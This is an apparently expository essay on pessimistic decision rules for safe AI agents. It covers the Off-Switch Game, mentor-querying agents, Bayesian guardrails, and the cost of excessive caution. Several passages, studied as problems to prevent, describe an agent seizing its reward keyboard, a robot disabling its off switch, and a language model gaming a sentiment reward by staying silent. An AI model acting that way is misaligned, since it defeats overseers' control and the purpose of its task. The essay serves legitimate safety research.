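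This works even if the designers can't describe E, but the β it requires may be extreme. If the doctored copy has a prior probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs β to be at least 0.99999999. A long initial period of mentoring makes the true model more probable, but it doesn't change the ratio between the true model's probability and the doctored copy's. If the prior halves with each extra bit in a model's program, and describing E takes 20 bits, the doctored copy is about a million times less probable than the true model, however much the agent has learned.

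The guarantee for an event E also covers only actions that cause E immediately. The theorem can cover delayed effects if it is applied to a different event, such as taking an action that will probably cause E next year. But that event may be harder to compute, and the theorem protects only against events simple enough for the agent's world-models to compute.

Even a very pessimistic agent can do better than copy its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays 1/2. The mentor averages 3/4. At any level of pessimism β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, because the mentor has taken both actions and heads pays more.

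### A missing model and an impossible calculation

All three results fail if the true world isn't on the agent's list. The true world's posterior probability is then always zero, the bound on its bad luck no longer applies, and there may be no doctored copy to make the disaster look bad. If NOVEL's true payoff is −1,000 and no model includes that possibility, a β of 0.95 protects the agent only because a different model happens to predict −10.

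Cohen and Hutter address this by making the list enormous. It can include every world that a computer program could simulate, which makes the assumption fairly harmless. But the agent is then impossible to run, because it would have to test infinitely many models against its whole history. Even with a short list, planning is infeasible in any complicated world. Their approximate algorithm looks ahead until later rewards hardly matter, which takes 459 steps with a discount of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01. With just 20 possible combinations of action, observation and reward at each step, it would have to consider about 10⁵⁹⁷ futures.

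The algorithm also takes the minimum over models separately at each step, whereas the agent's definition uses a single worst model for the whole policy. As with the two rules in Lavaland, the per-step version can be more cautious than the definition requires.

### Would a safe agent be useful?

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, Cohen cautioned that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe may never become much better than a human, and that practical approximations of the design may lose its safety guarantees. Cohen suggested one possible approximation, in which an adversary looks for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad.

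In a reply to michaelcohen, Rohin Shah wrote that people underrate how much safer AI systems would be if they just avoided doing drastic things in new situations. But Shah doubted that a method that uses no information about human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Shah had the same doubt about proposals to penalise an agent for its impact on the world.

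Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent could be useful. They suggest, hesitantly, that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real on the evidence they have, so an agent with β = 0.99 could beat a human mentor by using those patterns. This is plausible, but the safety theorem may need a β with several more nines, and far fewer of the patterns people miss would meet that higher threshold.

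Cohen thinks a lower β would be enough to prevent one important danger, that an agent seizes control of its own reward. Suppose operators type the rewards on a keyboard, and the agent has two models. In one, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in the other it depends on which keys somebody presses. Say good work earns 0.8 under both models, and taking over the keyboard earns 1 under the keyboard model and 0 under the satisfaction model. An agent that maximises average reward takes over the keyboard if it gives the keyboard model a probability above 0.8. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models does the work. Ordinary experience won't remove the satisfaction model, because the two models agree as long as the operators control the keyboard.

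### Deferring without pessimism

Even a risk-neutral agent can have a reason to defer if it can learn more about the reward before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies such a case. A robot is considering an action whose payoff to a human it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

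Suppose an action's payoff is +10 or −8 with equal probability, and the human knows which. If the robot acts at once, its expected payoff is 1. If it waits, a human who always chooses correctly allows the action when the payoff is +10 and stops it, for a payoff of 0, when it would be −8, so the expected payoff is 5. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone, entirely because the human's choice carries information about the payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the payoff could be positive or negative.

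If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 9e, which falls to 1 when e is 4/9. A robot that is confident the action is good will wait only if the human's error rate is much lower.

| Robot's probability of +10 | Act at once | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time | Error rate above which it won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4.1 | 44% |
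| 0.95 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

A robot is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the same reasoning leads a robot that is wrongly sure of itself not to defer. A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but in their simulations this also made the robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The model also leaves out other sources of information. A robot that could learn the payoff some other way might disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

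A risk-neutral robot asks a human only when the answer is worth more than the trouble of getting it. Under the unequal probabilities above, playing NOVEL has an expected payoff of 7.9, and a reliable human who could veto the disaster would raise that to 8.4. If asking reduced the payoff by more than 0.5, the robot would go ahead without asking. Even then, Cohen and Hutter's agent with β = 0.95 would refuse to play NOVEL on its own. Its mentor also has an easier task than the human at the off switch, who has to recognise a disastrous plan, because the mentor only has to avoid causing the disaster.

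### Choosing what to ask

Mindermann and colleagues extended inverse reward design in 2018 so that the robot asks the designer about the reward instead of interpreting a single one the designer has written. The robot offers a small set of candidate rewards, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in a given environment. The robot then updates its posterior and asks again, choosing each question to minimise its expected uncertainty. Comparing flawed rewards is easier for the designer than writing a perfect one. But the robot can't learn what lava is worth from questions about a map without lava, so it has to ask about varied environments.

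The question that removes the most uncertainty isn't always the most useful. In the NOVEL example, asking whether the first model is true removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty on average, but neither answer changes a risk-neutral agent's choice. Asking whether the disastrous model is true removes only 0.29 bits on average, but if the answer is yes, the agent switches from NOVEL, whose payoff would be −10, to COIN, whose payoff is 4. The probability of a yes is one in twenty, so this gain of 14 makes the question worth 0.7 on average.

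### Asking for help without a posterior

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the Bayesian approach because it needs a tractable posterior and a prior that includes the true world or something close to it. In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. This goal is demanding because even an agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

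Their agent never sees the payoffs, and learns only by asking what the mentor would do. In place of a prior, Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Write μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. For some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

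That isn't enough in general. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that a learner could master in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the rate of asking falls to zero as the planned number of rounds grows, and so does the total gap between the agent's chance of survival and the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same model and also measures the gap as a sum, which can represent total irreversible damage.

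These guarantees suit practical systems better than Cohen and Hutter's because the algorithm needs only distances between situations. But it must be given the class that the mentor's policy belongs to, and the assumption about similar situations can fail when a small difference matters a lot.

### Later work on cautious Bayesian agents

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism to imitation. A KL penalty is usually measured against a base model that imitates people. A careful imitator can't rule out every action people would never take, especially in new situations, so it gives such actions some probability. Reinforcement learning can then exploit them with only a small increase in KL divergence.

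To test this, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then stayed silent too, and silence counted as neutral. An automated judge preferred the base model's conversations 89% of the time, and still preferred them 85% of the time when the budget was 10. A budget of 10 allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often.

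They propose a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the demonstrator. The imitator asks for help with the remaining probability, which is 0.4 in the earlier example with three answers, whereas PEPO rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator, and can't take an action the demonstrator would never take.

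If we cube the agent's chance of asking the mentor at each step and add the results over all time, the total is finite, so requests become rare, though they needn't stop. For example, a chance of 1/√t at step t meets this condition and still produces about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps. The main obstacle is again computation. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble might stand in for the set of plausible models, but they are reluctant to endorse using one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility.

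*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set of theories in a guardrail that checks the actions of a separate agent. The guardrail keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories, so a smaller α means more caution. It blocks an action if any theory it keeps gives a probability of harm above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10% and only the disastrous model predicts harm from NOVEL. The average probability of harm is then 5%, so a guardrail that uses the average allows NOVEL, while the paper's guardrail blocks it if α is 0.05 or less.

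Bengio and colleagues tested this guardrail in a simulated game with ten actions and up to 25 rounds. The game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. Values in between performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the test gives little reason to prefer the worst case to a well-calculated average. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as one way to limit the excess caution.

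In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that, unlike the pessimistic agent, only estimates the probabilities of statements. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the system estimates that giving it would raise the probability of harm too much compared with staying silent. Withholding an answer can trigger a safe fallback. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare among the possible ones and training doesn't favour them. The proof doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes due to missing data. It also measures harm by the posterior, so the guardrail can miss a hazard that nothing in the data suggests.

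## Where pessimism produces timid choices

Without a mentor to explore for it, a pessimistic agent can forgo a lot of reward even when nothing goes wrong. Sometimes, though, caution sacrifices very little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example in which, apart from a small later reward common to both plans, one plan earns 311 on average but can fall to 44, while the other always earns 310. A worst-case rule chooses the second plan, giving up 1 on average to rule out a drop to 44, which seems a good trade.

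Pessimism is a much worse trade when the rejected option is far better on average, or when the feared outcome is barely possible. These losses are easy to overlook because missed opportunities, unlike accidents, usually leave no record.

### Good surprises look like bad ones

In the lava example, weights of −100, 0 and 100 for the unfamiliar terrain all fitted the designer's reward equally well. The robot built by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plans for the worst of these weights, so it would score any unfamiliar square at −100 and avoid a pot of gold as carefully as lava.

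Suppose the robot comes across 100 kinds of unfamiliar terrain, of which 99 are worth 100 each and one is worth −100. Entering all of them would yield 9,800, while avoiding all of them, as the robot does, yields nothing. The robot would make the same choices if 99 of the 100 were harmful. A prior under which most surprises are good doesn't change the minimum, as long as the set still includes a weight of −100.

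The Lavaland experiment didn't measure what the robot lost by being cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Lava was also the only new terrain on the test maps, so there was no beneficial new terrain for the robot to miss.

### Why an untried option stays untried

The loss from avoiding an unknown option grows when the same choice keeps coming up. Suppose an agent chooses 20 times between a sure 2 and an unknown option that pays either 0 every time or 10 every time. The agent can find out which by trying it once.

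A pessimistic agent takes the sure 2 in each of 20 rounds and ends with 40. Another agent tries the unknown option in the first round. If it yields 10, the agent keeps choosing it and ends with 200. If it yields 0, the agent switches to the sure option and ends with 38. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the second agent ends with 119 on average, so the pessimistic agent gives up an average of 79 to avoid a possible loss of 2.

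| Rounds | Always take the sure 2 | Try the unknown option first, equal odds | Chance of a 10 that makes trying worthwhile on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | above 20% |
| 5 | 10 | 29 | above 4.8% |
| 20 | 40 | 119 | above 1.2% |
| 100 | 200 | 599 | above 0.25% |

A strict worst-case agent won't try the unknown option even when it plans ahead. It can work out that one try would reveal the payoff, but in the worst case the try pays 0 and the agent ends with 38, less than the 40 it gets by never trying. Minimax regret favors trying, because the largest regret is 2 from trying and 160 from never trying.

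If an agent overrates an option, it tries the option, gets less than it expected and lowers its estimate, but if it underrates an option, it avoids it and never discovers the mistake. More experience with the option it prefers can even strengthen that preference. The agent that chose FAMILIAR over RARE by their lower bounds started with bounds of 0.41 for FAMILIAR and −0.46 for RARE. After another 10,000 rounds of FAMILIAR with the same average payoff, and with β held fixed, FAMILIAR's bound rises to 0.47 and RARE's is unchanged.

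Some learning rules prevent recovery even for options the agent does try. Heger's 1994 method for worst-case learning, which García and Fernández describe, keeps a value Q̂ for each action a in each state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates that value to

min{ Q̂(s, a), r + γ · maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) }

where γ discounts later rewards. The new value can never be higher than the old one. Suppose the agent starts by valuing COIN at 10 and each game ends after one toss. The first time COIN pays 8, its value drops to 8, and the first time it pays 0, its value drops to 0. A thousand further wins wouldn't raise it again.

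Gaskett tested this method in 2003 in a grid world with a cliff, where moves had random results and the agent always took the action it valued most. García and Fernández report that the extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. This is useful evidence about worst-case rules, although the test involved random outcomes rather than unknown payoffs. An agent that can't discard a false model may be giving something up for no protection, because a bad payoff that exists only in that model will never happen, whereas one that comes from chance sometimes will.

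### When every option has a disaster model

NOVEL looked bad in the running example because one model gave it a payoff of −10, while no model gave SAFE or COIN a payoff nearly that low. A designer who wants to guard against unforeseen disasters has to include many more models, and some of those will give familiar options terrible payoffs too.

Suppose the five original models share 99.7% of the probability equally, and the agent adds three disaster models with a probability of 0.1% each. SAFE pays −1,000 in the first, COIN pays −1,001 in the second, and NOVEL pays −999 in the third. In each disaster model, the other two options pay what they do in an original model where NOVEL pays 9. Each option's worst case is now its disaster payoff, so the agent chooses NOVEL, whose worst case is the least bad. The choice depends entirely on small differences between three far-fetched disasters.

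Measuring payoffs against a baseline doesn't restore a sensible ranking. If SAFE is the baseline, it scores 0 under every model, while COIN and NOVEL each score below −1,000 in their own disasters, so the agent chooses SAFE. If COIN is the baseline, the agent chooses COIN for the same reason. With enough disaster models, the agent chooses whichever action the designer set as the baseline.

Cohen and Hutter formalize this problem. In their framework, disaster means zero reward forever, so a large enough set of models can bring the worst-case value of every plan down to zero. When that happens, the agent can't use worst-case value to rank the plans, so it asks its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that this happens only a finite number of times. For the proof, they assume that actual rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so that experience eventually counts against the models that predict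 only zero reward.

Without a mentor, experience may help less. Playing SAFE once and receiving 2 refutes the model in which SAFE always yields −1,000, but NOVEL's disaster model survives until somebody plays NOVEL. The agent can therefore rule out some disaster models for options it already uses but not for untried ones, which gives it another reason to stick to what it knows. Models in which a familiar action causes disaster on its thousandth use are harder to refute, because they agree with everything the agent has seen.

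### When doing nothing is dangerous

A default helps an uncertain agent only if the default is fairly safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see it as an advantage of the initial-state baseline that an uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. That would be a poor rule for a helicopter, because a helicopter doesn't stay in place when the pilot lets go of the controls.

A baseline can hide the danger. Suppose a patient has an illness that may be mild or severe, and a doctor can either wait or give a drug with unpleasant side effects.

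| | Mild | Severe | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of waiting | −1 | −100 | −100 |
| Payoff of treating | −10 | −20 | **−20** |
| Waiting, measured against waiting | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Treating, measured against waiting | −9 | 80 | −9 |

With the original payoffs, the worst-case rule recommends the drug, but if we subtract the payoff of waiting, it recommends waiting. The drug's worst case is now the mild illness, where treatment does slightly more harm than waiting, so its benefit in the severe case no longer affects the choice. If the two cases are equally likely, this change of baseline lowers the average payoff by 35.5.

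A designer can make the same mistake without subtracting anything, by listing the payoff of inaction as 0 on the grounds that inaction changes nothing. The drug's worst case is then −20, and waiting again ranks higher. The assumption is easy to miss because people usually think of the new option as the uncertain one. Clinicians, for example, may have several models of what the drug does but only one of what happens if they wait.

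Minimax regret is better here. The largest regret is 80 for waiting and 9 for treating, so the doctor treats. But this rule doesn't help if someone has already replaced the −100 in the table with a 0. The designer has to model the consequences of inaction, including the harm that continues in the meantime, as carefully as the consequences of action.

### Margins that add up over a long plan

A margin that seems modest for one decision can grow very large over a plan with many steps. Suppose an agent estimates that each of a plan's 100 steps is worth 1, but each estimate could be off by up to 0.8 either way. If the agent assumes the worst at every step, it values the plan at 20 instead of 100 and prefers a sure 70.

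All 100 errors would have to be as bad as possible for the plan to be worth so little. In a 2004 paper called *The Price of Robustness*, the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed limiting how many uncertain quantities can take their worst values at once. If the limit is Γ, this plan is worth

100 − 0.8Γ

If the errors are independent and average zero, the chance that the plan does worse than this is at most exp(−Γ²/200).

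| Steps assumed to go as badly as possible | Value of the plan | Chance of doing worse, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84 | 13.5% |
| 30 | 76 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 68 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 20 | 0 |

The price of robustness is the payoff an agent gives up for protection. Here, an agent that assumes the worst at all 100 steps takes the sure 70 and gives up 30 on average. The plan had less than a one in a thousand chance of yielding below 70, so most of what the agent gives up adds almost no safety.

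However, this reasoning assumes that the errors are independent. If the agent has misjudged one quantity that affects every step, all 100 payoffs can fall by 0.8 together, and 20 is a realistic worst case. Ten rounds of NOVEL had this structure because the same model was true in every round. An agent that doesn't know whether its errors share a cause can't tell whether it should value a plan nearer 76 or 20.

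In reinforcement learning, the margins add up across steps because each value estimate includes the estimated value of the next state. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a margin of 0.3 at every step lowers the estimated total by 0.3/(1 − 0.99), or 30. When no reward is above 1, the highest possible total is 100.

For penalties on departing from the behaviour in a dataset, Buckman and colleagues give an exact point at which the agent freezes. Their theoretical penalty at each step is α/(1 − γ)² times the size of the departure, where α runs from 0 to 1. They show that the algorithm simply imitates the dataset whenever α is at least 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, that covers every setting from 0.01 upwards, so 99% of the scale produces an agent that never tries to improve on its data. (They rescaled the penalty for their experiments, so the settings they used there are not on this scale.)

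The compromise that Gaskett proposed between ordinary and worst-case learning probably suffers from a similar build-up. García and Fernández give the rule, which values the next state at

(1 − β) · (value of its best action) + β · (value of its worst action)

At β = 0 this is ordinary learning, and at β = 1 it is extremely pessimistic. Gaskett found that β = 0.5 was already about as pessimistic as Heger's method, although the agent at least reached the goal in some cases.

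The half-way setting wasn't half as cautious, probably because the effect of β compounds with each step. The rule values each action as if the agent will take the worst available action with probability β at every later step. Suppose a route runs along the cliff for ten steps, and at each one the worst action is to walk off. Under this assumption, the chance of getting past the cliff is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, when β is 0.1, but only 1 in 1,024 when β is 0.5. A β that suits a short route can therefore be far too high for a long one.

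### How much pessimism to use

Buckman and colleagues write that the best degree of pessimism generally lies between none and the maximum. Their own guarantee doesn't tell a designer where to stop. For an agent that subtracts a fraction α of its uncertainty, the loss is at most

(1 + α) · (uncertainty about the best policy) + (1 − α) · (largest uncertainty about any policy)

If the best policy has an uncertainty of 1 and the most uncertain policy has 10, the bound is 11 − 9α, which falls from 11 to 2 as α goes from 0 to 1. The bound never rises with α, because the best policy can't be more uncertain than the most uncertain policy. Any argument for a smaller α has to be based on how agents do on ordinary problems, which a worst-case bound doesn't describe.

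Buckman and colleagues point out that an agent restricted to a fixed dataset can't choose α by trying several values and keeping the one that works best, because it isn't allowed to test the resulting policies in the environment.

Their experiments on simplified Atari games illustrate the difficulty. They chose a single penalty for all four games through a small manual search on one of them, Breakout, using only the most predictable and the most random data. On Freeway, the penalised agent did much worse than the unpenalised one on data of intermediate randomness, which the search hadn't covered. A penalty tuned for Freeway might have done better, but they didn't test this.

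Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan argue in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* for a validation buffer, a store of experience set aside to check the agent's estimates. Such a check can reveal that an agent undervalues actions in its records, but not that it undervalues an action nobody has taken. Most of the harm from timidity comes from undervaluing these untried actions.

Agents that are still gathering data can adjust their pessimism, which allows a cleaner measurement of the harm done by excess caution. Cetin and Celiktutan started with a strong existing method for controlling simulated bodies from camera images. It used the lower of two value networks' predictions, which is equivalent to a fixed penalty on the networks' disagreement. They replaced that penalty with their learned one and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. A third version was also more optimistic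 early in training because it subtracted 0.5 from the multiplier on disagreement when choosing actions. This bonus shrank gradually to zero.

The table shows the results on 12 difficult tasks, many with rare rewards, after 1.5 million frames of experience. A method counted as a top scorer on a task if it came within half a standard deviation of the best score.

| Penalty | Average score | Tasks with a top score |
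|---|---|---|
| Lower of two predictions | 545 | 3 |
| Learned | 620 | 8 |
| Learned, with early optimism | **640** | **11** |

Replacing the fixed penalty raised the average by 14%, and early optimism added another 3%. Cetin and Celiktutan think the original method did badly on some tasks because its pessimism kept it from exploring, and they found that early optimism helped most on the tasks where this often happened. This is stronger evidence than their ninefold speed-up on the walking task, where the new agent also had more value networks and trained more on each piece of experience than the standard algorithm did. The new agent was about 2.5 times faster than a rival that had both of those advantages.

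The simulated bodies could fall repeatedly without harm, so these scores show how pessimism affects performance when exploring has benefits but almost no dangers. Work from 2024 and 2025 also suggests that pessimism can be excessive or unnecessary in other settings. The most cautious version of Bengio and colleagues' guardrail blocked nearly every action, and Ni and colleagues' agent matched leading pessimistic methods without any penalty on its value estimates.

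### Less timid rules and their limits

The simplest remedy for an uninformative worst case is to leave out improbable models. In the example with three disaster models, Cohen and Hutter's rule with β = 0.99 keeps only the five original models, which together have a probability of 99.7%. The minimum is informative again, and the agent takes COIN. García and Fernández explain that Heger suggested a similar remedy for chance outcomes, in which the agent ignores returns whose probability is below a chosen level.

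But a cut-off by probability drops unlikely models no matter how bad the outcomes they predict. Suppose COIN's disaster model predicts a loss of a million instead of 1,001. COIN's mean is then about −996, so a risk-neutral agent would refuse it. The pessimistic agent has dropped that model, so it still values COIN at 4. An agent that considers only the worst of its remaining models can therefore be more reckless than one that averages over all its models.

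CVaR keeps the disaster models but limits their weight. The next table also includes the entropic measure, which is often suggested as another milder substitute for the minimum. Each measure is applied to an option's eight mean payoffs, one per model, as with the agent averse only to ignorance.

| Option | Worst model | CVaR, worst half | Entropic, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | −1,000 | 0.0 | −930.9 |
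| COIN | −1,001 | **2.0** | −931.9 |
| NOVEL | **−999** | −1.0 | **−929.9** |

CVaR restores the order the options had before the agent added the disasters, with COIN first and NOVEL last. It still picks COIN when the agent averages over only the worst 1% of models. The entropic measure doesn't help with this τ. The exponential gives a loss of 1,000 so much weight that, even at a probability of one in a thousand, each option's value is only about 69 above its worst case, so the agent again compares only the disasters. A much larger τ would reduce their influence, but it would also make the agent nearly indifferent to the −10 model it was originally worried about.

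CVaR's own weakness is that it needs believable probabilities for the disasters. If COIN's disaster has a probability of 0.3% instead of 0.1%, its CVaR falls to −2.0 and the agent switches to SAFE. Hardly anyone could defend one of those probabilities over the other. CVaR can also remain too cautious in practice, as the option-pricing test showed.

Some measures produce even more timid choices than one might expect. García and Fernández describe an investment problem in which one asset was hard to sell and might default. An agent that maximised the Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with its spread, almost never bought that asset. The running example suggests a reason. SAFE has no spread, so its ratio is infinite and it would beat COIN and NOVEL even if it paid 0.01.

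Another approach is to be pessimistic only about harm that the agent can't undo. In work by Moldovan and Abbeel that García and Fernández describe, the agent maximises its average return but may only visit states from which it can get back to where it started with at least the probability the designer sets. An agent like this could try the unknown option that pays 0 or 10, because a bad result still leaves the sure 2 available, but it would stay out of anything it recognised as lava.

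This puts the caution where mistakes do the most harm, and it seems the best of these remedies when the agent knows which actions it can reverse. In unfamiliar terrain it often won't know, so it also needs a rule for handling that uncertainty. Small risks also accumulate. If an agent makes 100 plans, each with an independent 1% chance of stranding it, it has a 63% chance of ending up stranded. A robot that can still drive home may also have done harm along the way, such as breaking a vase. Waiting can be irreversible too, as it may be for the patient with the severe illness.

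Exploring where mistakes do little harm avoids some of these problems. Suppose the agent facing 20 rounds can put a tenth of the first round into the unknown option and the rest into the sure one. If the unknown option yields 0, the agent's total is 39.8, and if it yields 10, the total is 192.8. The average is 116.3, nearly as high as with a full trial, and the agent can lose at most 0.2.

Strict maximin still rules out the small trial, because its worst case of 39.8 is below the sure total of 40. García and Fernández describe rules that maximise the average return subject to a minimum, which suit a designer who already has a fairly good policy and wants to improve it. If we apply the same idea to the worst case and allow a loss of 1% from the sure total, the floor is 39.6, and the agent can run the small trial but not the full one. García and Fernández warn that such thresholds are hard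 to set, since they can easily be too strict or too lax. Small trials also have to be informative. A low dose of a drug may be harmless when the full dose isn't, and some disasters can't happen on a small scale.

Mistakes in a simulator do no real harm, but the agent can learn about an unknown payoff from it only if the simulator's builders knew something the agent doesn't. If the simulator draws NOVEL's payoff from the agent's five original models, even a million simulated rounds won't change the probability of the −10 model.
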